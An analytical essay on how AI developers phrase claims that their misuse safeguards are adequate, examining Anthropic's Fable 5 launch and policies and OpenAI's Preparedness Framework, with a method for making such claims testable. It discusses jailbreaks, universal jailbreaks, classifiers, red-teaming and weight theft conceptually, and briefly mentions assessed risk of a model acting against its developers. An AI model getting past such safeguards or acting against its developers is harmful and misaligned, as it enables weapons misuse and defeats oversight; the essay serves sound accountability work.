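# How AI developers word their claims that misuse safeguards are adequate

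## What safeguard claims are and where they appear

A safeguard claim is a published statement by a company that builds large AI models about how well it stops people from using them to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It may assess a single measure or judge whether all the measures together are good enough to justify releasing the model. Developers make these claims in policies, technical reports and launch announcements, and the wording can vary a good deal.

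Two claims about one model show why claims about safeguards are hard to interpret. On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it later withdrew and then redeployed. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that the model's new safeguards were "robust enough for a general release", but also that it is "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should have blocked, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that works across most harmful requests in a domain.

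The two sentences are consistent as long as "robust enough" means something less than unbreakable. Anthropic's stated goal is to make any remaining jailbreak so slow and costly that the company can detect and stop it before anyone uses it at scale. A reader can conclude that Anthropic allows for someone getting past the safeguards and is counting on noticing in time, but not that nobody will misuse Fable 5. The post gives no figure for how slow or costly a jailbreak must be.

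In the paragraph just before "robust enough", however, Anthropic recalled its hope, stated in April, of releasing models this capable to everyone once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". Readers who continue will probably conclude that Anthropic now has such safeguards, although it never quite states this in the post. This is an implied claim, meaning one that readers conclude from a sentence that does not state it.

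### The safeguards and the terms that go with them

Developers rely on four main kinds of misuse safeguard. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they flag as harmful. Monitoring means searching stored traffic for misuse, which is why Anthropic now keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. Access limits restrict who can use the model. For example, Anthropic offers Fable 5's underlying model to a small group of vetted defenders as Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted.

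The new safeguards in Fable 5 are mostly classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a two-stage design for cyber misuse. A probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activations and sends anything suspicious to a trained language model, which uses the probe's result in determining whether to block the request. In most of Anthropic's products, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead. Anthropic explained in a later post on its biology classifiers that any classifier flags some harmless requests (false positives) and misses some harmful ones (false negatives). For the launch, Anthropic chose broad classifiers that sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. Even so, it reported that the classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

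A developer's own policy usually requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judges that it falls short of CB-2, though it calls the CB-2 judgment "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic made the same two judgments about the successor, Fable 5.1, in its September 2026 system card, again with some uncertainty, and kept the same biological safeguards.

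Both thresholds rest on uplift, the extra help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools give. The size of the uplift depends on which other tools one counts. In the launch post, Anthropic compares the model with sources such as internet search engines. In the system card, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no cyber uplift "relative to Opus 4.8", its own earlier model. The system card's test is much easier to pass because it doesn't count the help Opus 4.8 already gives an attacker. Its conclusion also depends on the classifiers firing.

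Developers test whether their safeguards trigger when they should by red-teaming, which means paying or inviting people to try to defeat them. Anthropic reported that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. It also reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness that lets a user interact with the model as if the safeguards were absent. Other developers define the term differently, so two reports of "no universal jailbreak" may not mean the same thing.

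Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic describes it as "low but still not negligible" for CB-1. For CB-2, it rates the risk as low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty. It adds that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model), which classifiers do not protect against.

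### From the framework to the launch post

Developers normally make a claim such as "robust enough for a general release" in the last of three linked documents, which they write for different readers.

The first document in the chain is the safety framework, a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary. Its first users are the people inside the company who have to apply it, but regulators now read it too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Because frameworks change, a reader has to check which version was in force on the day of a claim. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September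 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

Developers then argue that a particular model meets the standard. They do this in a system card, the report they publish with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards, or in a separate safeguards report. At Anthropic, subject experts write up the findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. The Fable 5 card is more than 300 pages long, and few people besides specialists will read it all. Anthropic's separate *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's safeguards "qualify" for a standard in its framework. The public version is a redacted form of a more detailed internal report.

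Since February 2026 Anthropic has split the argument further, between risk reports and system cards. The *Risk Report* (2026) was the first of a series that covers all the company's models and safeguards together and rates the overall risk. A system card now covers only what a new model changes. Readers therefore need both the risk report and the system card to see the full case for a claim about Fable 5.

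The launch post comes last. It contains prices, benchmark scores and praise from early customers, so Anthropic evidently wrote it for buyers and the press. The verdict on the safeguards takes up a sentence or two.

The cyber claim for Fable 5 became less hedged between Anthropic's system card and the press coverage. Anthropic's companion framework sorts cyber capability into two tiers, and Anthropic places Mythos 5 in the lower one. It added the new cyber classifiers voluntarily because the model had done so well on its tests, so a reader looking for the written rule behind "robust enough" may find that no rule required them. The system card says the evidence "suggests" that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The launch post opens with a model that Anthropic has "made safe for general use" and mentions universal jailbreaks only much later. Axios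 reported the same day, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), that the safeguards "prevent everyday coders" from hacking infrastructure with the model. The phrase "everyday coders" narrows the claim a little, but "prevent" leaves out the doubt that Anthropic's technical staff had expressed.

### Hedged and categorical claims

A hedged claim contains words of degree, belief or possibility that weaken it, such as "substantially", "we believe" or "may". A categorical claim has no such limits, as when a developer says that its safeguards "prevent" misuse or that its model is "robust to jailbreaks". Linguists have studied hedging for half a century, and two of their ideas are useful here.

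One definition of "hedge" comes from Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, who used the name for words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Lakoff observed that many sentences are true to a degree, and described this using fuzzy set theory, in which a thing belongs to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. On his rough scale for American men, someone 5'7" is tall to degree 0.3 and very tall only to degree 0.1. A man's degree of being very tall never exceeds his degree of being tall, which is why "very tall" implies "tall" and not the reverse.

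"Robust", like "tall", is a matter of degree. How robust safeguards are depends on something measurable, such as the number of hours a skilled attacker needs to get past them, but the word doesn't specify how many hours are enough. Adding "enough for a general release" sets a cutoff, but the developer decides where it lies. Lakoff also noticed that "technically" suggests a thing satisfies a definition but lacks something important that usually goes with it, so a developer's claim that its safeguards "technically" meet a standard would be a reason for caution.

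The other idea concerns the writer's commitment. Hyland (2005), in *Stance and engagement*, studied 240 research articles in eight disciplines and interviewed academics. He treats hedges such as "possible", "might" and "perhaps" as signs that a writer is withholding full commitment to a statement, and boosters such as "clearly", "obviously" and "demonstrate" as expressions of certainty. Readers can't infer a writer's real confidence from these words. One sociologist told Hyland about building "a façade of authority" and wanting to stand behind a claim even when uncertain. In an earlier study of 56 papers, *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge*, Hyland (1998) found that the use of both devices varied widely between disciplines, so the wording depends on convention as well as evidence. Hyland studied academics, not companies, but the same problem probably applies to launch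 posts, which are meant to sell a product.

The hedges Lakoff describes mostly limit how far something is true, and those Hyland describes limit how sure the writer is. Developers also limit the cases and the period that a safeguard claim covers. The examples below come from Anthropic's launch post and system card for Fable 5.

| What the hedge limits | Words used | What the reader still needs to know |
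|---|---|---|
| Degree | "extremely difficult", "significantly reduce" | How much, and compared with what |
| Confidence | "we believe", "the evidence suggests" | What the belief rests on |
| Scope | "on long-form agentic tasks", "single-turn requests" | What happens in the cases left out |
| Time | "so far", "not yet" | When the testing stopped, and what has happened since |

Small differences in the wording of risk levels matter more than they seem to. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card because it described the risk of the model itself acting against its developers' intentions as "low", while the body of the card described it as "very low". The company evidently treats these as different levels of risk.

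The limits of a safeguard claim can appear far from the claim itself. Anthropic wrote that its classifiers "prevent Fable from making any progress" on a set of cyber tasks, and disclosed in the caption of the accompanying graph that nobody in these tests tried to evade the safeguards. The claim therefore covers only users who make no effort to hide what they are doing, but a reader who missed the caption would naturally assume it included determined attackers.

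A hedged claim can tell readers more than a categorical one if it is testable, meaning that one can say in advance what observation would show it false. For example, a developer might write, "We believe that outside testers will get useful answers to at most 5 of these 100 harmful requests in 200 hours." Six useful answers in that time would show this claim false. Another developer might write, "Our model is robustly protected against misuse." This claim is categorical, but after any particular failure the developer could reply that the protection was robust all the same.

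### Why the wording matters more than it did

A developer can argue that a model is safe to release by showing either that it lacks dangerous capabilities or that the release is safe even if it has them. Until the spring of 2025, developers made the first argument. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, traces the change through releases from May to August 2025. In those months Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all announced that their most powerful models might have biology capabilities dangerous enough to give extremists (though not states) substantial help towards making a bioweapon. Their case for release then depended on the claims that safeguards stop misuse by people who reach the model through the company's own service, and that security stops extremists from stealing the weights.

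When developers argued that a model could not help much with misuse anyway, a vague sentence about safeguards did little harm. Now the case for release depends on that sentence. Anthropic acknowledges this in the Fable 5 card, saying that when its protections keep the risk low, it may write less about whether a model has crossed a threshold, because that question has become "less load-bearing". In the same card, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". If the claims about the safeguards are wrong, little else in the argument supports putting the model on general sale.

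The AI Lab Watch author considers stolen weights and misaligned models much bigger dangers than misuse through a company's own service. A reader can agree with that ranking and still want developers' claims about misuse safeguards to be accurate. According to the blog, preventing this kind of misuse is much easier than solving the problems that come later, so how developers describe their safeguards now gives some idea of how far to trust them on the harder problems.

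To judge a safeguard claim, an evaluator first finds the standard behind it, then restates the claim so that it could be proved false, and then works out what readers will take it to mean, since they may infer more than the developer wrote. Comparing the claim with test results is worthwhile only after these steps, and can be done for Anthropic's 2025 report, for other developers' models and for Fable 5. If the claim fails the comparison, the evaluator can take it to a watchdog, a regulator or a court, or return it to the developer for rewriting.

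## Finding the standard a claim is measured against

When a developer calls its safeguards sufficient, it usually states what they must be sufficient for in its safety framework, not in the claim itself. To find that standard, a reader needs the version of the framework in force when the claim was made, the capability threshold the model had reached, and the requirements for safeguards at that threshold. The reader also needs to check how the developer defines harm, since it may have committed to preventing only very large disasters.

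It is easy to check a claim against the wrong version of a policy. Anthropic (2026) lists the versions of its policy on a public page. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the release of Fable 5, and revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2). Anthropic therefore judged Fable 5 to fall below a threshold it had just revised. The company says it wanted the threshold to track the threat more closely, which is a reasonable aim, but anyone comparing this judgment with one about an earlier model needs to know that the threshold changed. Similarly, in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in the same month that it first activated the protections that include that standard. The page links to marked-up comparisons for the small revisions of 2026, but not for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite.

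OpenAI and Anthropic have each changed their standard for misuse safeguards since 2024, and the newer wording leaves more to the company's own judgment. The changes are still improvements in some ways, because OpenAI's old rule measured the wrong thing and Anthropic now publishes more of its reasoning.

### OpenAI: from a grade to "sufficiently minimize"

Until April 2025, OpenAI's rule was simple to apply. It reran its capability tests on a model with the safeguards in place and graded the result low, medium, high or critical. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". OpenAI could continue developing a model graded high, but not one graded critical. It published its findings with each major release, so readers could compare the grade with the deployment limit.

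Two months later OpenAI dropped the rule. The change log of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, calls re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". OpenAI doesn't explain the flaw there, but it is probably that the tests mainly measured how the model responded to people who asked openly. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will also refuse them in a test and score low, even if an attacker with a working jailbreak could extract every answer.

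In version 2, a model that reaches the High capability threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before OpenAI deploys it. According to an appendix, the company could show this by identifying every plausible known way of using the model to cause severe harm and arguing that at least one of three claims covers each. "Robustness" means that users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, for example because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks. "Usage monitoring" means that OpenAI stops or catches malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. "Trust-based access" means that the people OpenAI gives access to won't misuse the model.

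OpenAI also lists evidence that might support each claim. For robustness, it suggests measuring how often red-teamers succeed with a given amount of resources. For monitoring, it suggests measuring how long the company takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak. Both measures are sensible, and a bad result on either would clearly count against the claim. But OpenAI gives no pass mark for any measure on the list, and it warns that the list is illustrative and many of the techniques need further research.

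The explanation is also partly circular. Safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk if each route to severe harm is "sufficiently addressed", and monitoring is adequate if it works within "an acceptable time frame". The word "known" weakens the test further, because if an attacker finds a new route a month after release, OpenAI can reply that it had covered all the plausible routes known at the time. In the robustness claim itself, though, OpenAI states categorically that users "cannot" use the model to cause the harm. A single serious jailbreak would refute that claim, but it wouldn't necessarily show that OpenAI had failed to minimize the risk "sufficiently".

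Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI undertakes to identify, for each safeguard, a method of measuring how well it works "and an efficacy threshold". If the company follows its own procedure, it has a threshold for every safeguard it relies on, but it doesn't promise to publish them. The internal Safeguards Report has to include details of how effective the safeguards are, the residual risk and any notable limitations. OpenAI promises the public only "information about safeguards", which it may redact or summarize. Someone assessing an OpenAI claim should therefore ask what the efficacy threshold was and whether the company set it before seeing the test results.

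The new wording made it easier to challenge a claim with relevant evidence. A jailbreak found after release now bears directly on the robustness claim, whereas under the old rule it had no direct bearing on the grade. But it is now much harder to tell whether the safeguards pass, because readers can no longer compare a published grade with a published limit.

An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. When OpenAI announced version 2, it described the group's job more plainly as recommending whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI will seek outside testing of the safeguards if it judges that a release warrants it and if good testing is available.

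The standard for sufficient safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. The advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in its assessment. If a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, as long as it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and finds that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise. The disclosure requirement helps readers because lowering the standard quietly would break the rule.

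#### The missing standard for Critical models

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework does not specify safeguards for the higher threshold, Critical. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified them, and that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

One of OpenAI's models seems to have reached the critical threshold before the company published a revised framework. On 18 August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra had neared the critical threshold for cyber capability. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, and cited its framework by linking to the April 2025 announcement of version 2. The post has its own section on the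 safeguards that critical capabilities require, so a reader has to look for the standard in the same document that presents the model's safeguards. The framework doesn't show whether OpenAI set the standard before it tested the safeguards.

It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI followed the rule about halting. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company had paused some training for two weeks, was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and had suspended much Astra-related research until the work could meet a tougher security standard. These steps fall short of a complete halt, but version 2 requires one only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, which it could have done privately.

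#### A second framework with a lower bar for harm

OpenAI now has another framework in force alongside the first. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The test there is whether residual risk falls "within acceptable levels". If the risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has added measures that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the same phrase used earlier.

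The two frameworks cover harm on very different scales. In the Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The governance framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. If criminals used a model for a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion worth of property, the attack would be well within the scope of the governance framework but far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold. A statement that OpenAI has sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm, in the Preparedness Framework's sense, therefore does not cover such an attack.

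In the governance framework, OpenAI promises to document why a model's risks are acceptable, "including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This would be very useful to an evaluator because it comes close to stating in advance what would show the claim false. However, OpenAI promises only to write the justification down, so an outsider would have to ask for it.

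### Anthropic: from required protections to "a strong argument"

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a set of safeguards for each of several AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model became capable enough, Anthropic had to put the next level's safeguards in place. In version 2, from October 2024, Anthropic removed much of the detail about particular measures and instead described the result they had to achieve. At ASL-3, safeguards against misuse had to be "robust to persistent attempts" to misuse the dangerous capability, and Anthropic listed seven criteria for judging this. A system open to the general public had to pass intensive red-teaming. Anthropic also kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

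In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's policy split the company's standard into its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. The latest revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), lists the two in adjacent columns of a table, with a row for each capability threshold. A reader who quotes a recommendation as Anthropic's promise will misstate the policy.

For CB-1, the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, the recommendation is that a developer "make a strong argument" that individual users and relatively small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the developer's products or stealing the model's weights. The argument will probably have to include a strong case that the safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Given the two adverbs, a jailbreak that works occasionally,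 or that works well until the developer patches it a few days later, might be compatible with the recommendation.

At CB-1, Anthropic itself commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". It says it expects to meet the industry recommendation continuously but can't guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting.

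The commitment about classifiers is easier to test than the recommendation. Anthropic could run the same attacks against its original and current classifiers and compare the results, although outsiders couldn't repeat this without access to both. But Anthropic designed the original classifiers for earlier models. If a new model can give an attacker far more help than those models could, safeguards that are just as hard to break as the original ones leave a greater risk.

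The two columns differ more at CB-2. Anthropic recommends protection strong enough that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to work with policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It doesn't repeat its earlier statement that it expects to meet the recommendation. Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that a CB-2 model's safeguards follow its policy even if they fall short of what it recommends for the industry.

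The table has no row for cyberattacks, and Anthropic added Fable 5's cyber classifiers voluntarily. For cyberattacks, the standard behind the claim that the safeguards are "robust enough for a general release" is therefore Anthropic's judgment at the time of the launch.

#### What version 3 lets readers check

Version 3 gives readers more to examine. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must analyze the risk that remains after safeguards, and discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it is meeting the recommended standard. Anthropic must disclose when it has redacted something, and tries to explain why. If a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must keep its practice in line with the description or report noteworthy changes, which makes a careful description more useful than a general word such as "robust".

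Version 3 of Anthropic's policy made it harder to decide whether the company has met the standard, because it replaced version 2's criteria, which a reader could check one at a time, with a test of whether an argument is "strong". Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty in the policy, writing that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

A developer can still lay out its argument so that critics can dispute specific parts. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic divided its case about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, some with their own supporting claims, and gave them different strengths, such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". A critic can dispute one claim while accepting the other seven. The same format would suit a claim about misuse safeguards, because readers need to know whether the case rests mainly on classifiers,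 on monitoring or on a belief that few attackers have the necessary skill.

Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If the case depends heavily on a comparison with the risks from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it. External reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and must publish their findings. But Anthropic has to call them in only when a model has both crossed the threshold for automating AI research and has a public report that omits so much that an outsider couldn't assess the conclusion. The trust can also request a review. Crossing a chemical or biological threshold doesn't trigger one, so the people with the strongest reason to check a biological safeguard claim may have to rely on Anthropic's account. A separate outside review, roughly once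 a year, covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

| Framework | What the safeguards must achieve | Stated criteria | Who decides | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, High threshold | "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Robustness, monitoring or trusted access covers every plausible known route; no published pass marks | CEO or designated person, on the advisory group's recommendation; board can reverse | Optional |
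| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Residual risk "within acceptable levels" | Risk tiers, safety margins and a written justification | OpenAI, informed by its advisory group | Experts, "as available and appropriate" |
| Anthropic, own plan at CB-1 | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Classifiers at least as robust as the first ones | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Required only for heavily redacted reports on models past the AI research threshold, or if the trust asks |
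| Anthropic, industry recommendation at CB-1 | "a strong argument" that misuse won't become significantly more likely | Safeguards hard to jailbreak reliably and sustainably | Each developer for now; Anthropic would prefer third parties | Anthropic favors independent review |

### Why developers want flexible wording

Anthropic's main defense of version 3 is that the science isn't ready for firmer rules. Its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), says that fixed capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

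This is a good explanation of why a developer can't reliably estimate the chance that its model will help someone build a weapon, but it is a weaker reason for leaving safeguard standards vague. Anthropic describes the difficulty of measuring what a model can do for an attacker, whereas a safeguard test measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguard. Developers already report such results. Anthropic gave the number of hours that bug bounty participants had spent on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI's list of possible evidence includes the time it takes to patch one. Choosing how many hours are enough would involve judgment, but a company can make that judgment before the test and publish it.

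One of Anthropic's own goals sets a fairly definite comparison. In February 2026 the company set out to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that would match or exceed all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological classifiers between April and September. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the test was whether the system's findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which leaves some room for interpretation. The goal also concerns how well the company looks for weaknesses and doesn't limit how many may remain. Even so, it has a deadline and a named comparison, unlike the standard of "a strong argument".

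Developers also say that detailed rules age badly. Anthropic's experience with its first policy partly supports this. The policy required a "6x scaling buffer" between the models it tested and the point of danger, but in 2024 the company admitted that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. In the same review, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. The delay probably did no harm, but anyone could recognize it as a missed deadline because the policy gave an exact interval. If the standard is "a strong argument", a company may never notice that it has fallen short by a similar margin.

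Vague rules also go out of date. OpenAI had not specified the safeguards for Critical models, presumably so that it could write them once it knew more, and then had to rewrite its framework while it was already dealing with Astra. These documents are also easy to change. Anthropic revised its policy so often in 2026 that it could have corrected a number that turned out to be wrong in March by the end of the summer.

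Another argument for flexibility is that developers need to use their judgment, but a standard that set a measurable outcome would leave them just as free to do so. Anthropic now regards specific lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid" and prefers to say what kind of argument a developer should make and which attackers it should address. Naming the attackers helps, because a reader can then object that testing a safeguard against amateurs is little evidence that it would stop a well-funded group. A list of controls can also give false comfort if a company installs everything on it and the controls don't work. With a measurable outcome, a developer could choose any mixture of classifiers and monitoring, as long as testers with a stated level of skill failed to get past it for a stated time.

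GovAI reports a subtler argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Readers might then have got a misleading picture of the risk. The argument is plausible, and CB-2 is the sort of case it describes, since Anthropic found the judgment on Mythos 5 much less clear than before. If crossing a threshold has fewer consequences, the company can be more candid about where the model stands, but readers can no longer infer much about the safeguards from a statement that the model has crossed it.

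Anthropic's last reason is competition. It argues that if it stopped to build better safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is an argument for promising less, but it doesn't explain why the promise should be vague. A developer can define a standard exactly and admit that it may not always meet it. Anthropic has partly done this by putting its plans and its recommendations in separate columns, but the recommendations would need cutoffs before anyone could measure the gap between the two.

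### Critics of version 3

Critics have focused on how little version 3 binds Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, who had criticized Anthropic's response to the leak of a bill it had drafted. Calvin objects that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risk. He also says its companion compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

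The first complaint is mostly right but a little too broad. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also commits to a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument. It would then wait until its own protections were at least as good as theirs. "Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automating AI research, so neither commitment applies to a model that is dangerous only in biology. In cases its commitments don't cover, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

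Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin by listing sacrifices the company had made, including aggressive filtering of biology requests and a delay to Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices were substantial, and describes the company's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate. Amodei's examples are a reason to believe that Anthropic takes misuse seriously, but they don't help a reader work out what "robust enough" means. A company under different leadership or greater commercial pressure could keep the same wording and do much less.

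METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also faced the problem of judging an argument when it looked at Anthropic's risk reporting. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument, and by that standard a flaw in the method counts against the claim even when the conclusion is true. The doubts about method would be secondary if the standard were only that risk must be low.

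## Turning the wording into something that could be false

A developer's framework seldom contains a pass mark, so an evaluator usually has to work out from the claim itself what result would count against it. Eight questions are enough for this, each to be answered from the developer's own documents. If the documents leave any of them unanswered, the developer can dispute almost any bad result.

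| Slot | What to write in it | What the developer can reply if it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The model, product and set of safeguards | We have changed the classifiers since then |
| Harm | The type of misuse and how serious it is | We never meant to block that request |
| Attacker | Skill, money and time | No realistic attacker is that good |
| Kind of attack | A single request, a long conversation, an automated search, many accounts | We were describing ordinary requests |
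| Measure | What the testers counted | The answer was too vague to be useful |
| Threshold | The result at which the claim fails | One failure in that many attempts is still robust |
| Comparison | An earlier model, a rival, a search engine | Other models give the same answer |
| Duration | How long the claim should hold | It was true at release |

Any of these replies might be fair in a particular case. But readers can't tell in advance which ones the developer will use, so they can't tell what the claim rules out.

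An evaluator should fill in the slots before looking at test results, because someone who already knows about a jailbreak will be tempted to let their opinion of the company decide whether the claim covers it. An answer can come from another page of the same document, but if the document doesn't give one, the evaluator should write "not stated" instead of guessing what the developer meant. The last step is to complete the sentence "This claim is false if ...". If the evaluator can't complete it, the claim isn't testable.

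### Filling in the slots for one claim

One example is OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a product that browses the web and runs code for its users. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and, as a precaution, treated it as having reached the High threshold for biological and chemical capability, so OpenAI had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release, but wrote, "We believe this risk to be sufficiently minimized". It gave three reasons: such a jailbreak would be hard to find, people who tried might get banned, and OpenAI expected to notice and fix any that became public.

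The first four slots are easy to fill. The system is ChatGPT agent, with protections that cover all of its traffic. The harm is severe harm that results from the model helping either novices or experts obtain or make known biological threats. The attacker is someone who keeps probing the model for weeks or months, because OpenAI thinks making a weapon would take that long. The kind of attack is persistent probing, especially with universal jailbreaks.

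The other slots are harder to fill. OpenAI reports several measures, such as how often the model gives a safe answer to difficult prompts, but it doesn't say which of them determines whether the risk is sufficiently minimized, or what score would have been too low. It mentions "internal thresholds" for judging what red-teamers extracted, without publishing them. It also gives no comparison that would settle whether the risk is sufficiently minimized. As for duration, OpenAI promises to revisit its assumptions as conditions change but gives no date. So although OpenAI described the threat in detail, a reader can't complete the sentence "This claim is false if ...".

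OpenAI did set a pass mark for one component of the same system. Its first classifier, which picks out conversations about biology, had to catch at least 95% of them, and it caught 96% in testing. This target is testable, but meeting it supports a much narrower claim than the one about sufficiently minimized risk, because OpenAI used test prompts that resembled normal traffic and the classifier only has to recognize biology, not danger.

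The card also applies the framework's categorical robustness claim to ChatGPT agent: with the safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". It is clear what would make this claim false, but the plainest refutation would be a biological attack, which nobody should have to wait for. Evaluators of such a claim need a substitute that testers can measure safely, such as how many critical steps of a pathway they get real help with before OpenAI bans them.

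Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, proposes a similar test with six parts: the subject of the claim, its scope, the threat model, the threshold, the evidence and the consequence for the developer's decision. The consequence is worth adding to the eight slots, because a threshold means little if nothing happens when a model fails to meet it. Samadi also scores documents from 0 to 4 in eight weighted categories, for a total out of 100. Safeguards and residual risk carry the greatest weight, 18 points, but a document that scored zero there and full marks elsewhere would still total 82. That total understates the problem, because good answers elsewhere don't make up for an empty slot. Samadi is right, though, to rate the quality of the documentation separately from confidence in the evidence, since a developer can fill every slot and still be wrong.

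### What would refute the common formulas

Developers reuse the same few formulas. The examples below come from the ChatGPT agent card, Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic published the last on 30 June, when the US government lifted export controls that had led the company to suspend the model.

| Claim | What would refute it as written | Least addition that would make it testable |
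|---|---|---|
| Risk "sufficiently minimized" (OpenAI, 17 July 2025) | Nothing definite, because OpenAI decides what is sufficient | The most universal jailbreaks that may turn up in six months, or the most days a fix may take |
| "users cannot cause severe harm" by the listed pathways (OpenAI, 17 July 2025) | A user causing severe harm in one of these ways | A safe substitute, such as the number of critical steps testers may get help with |
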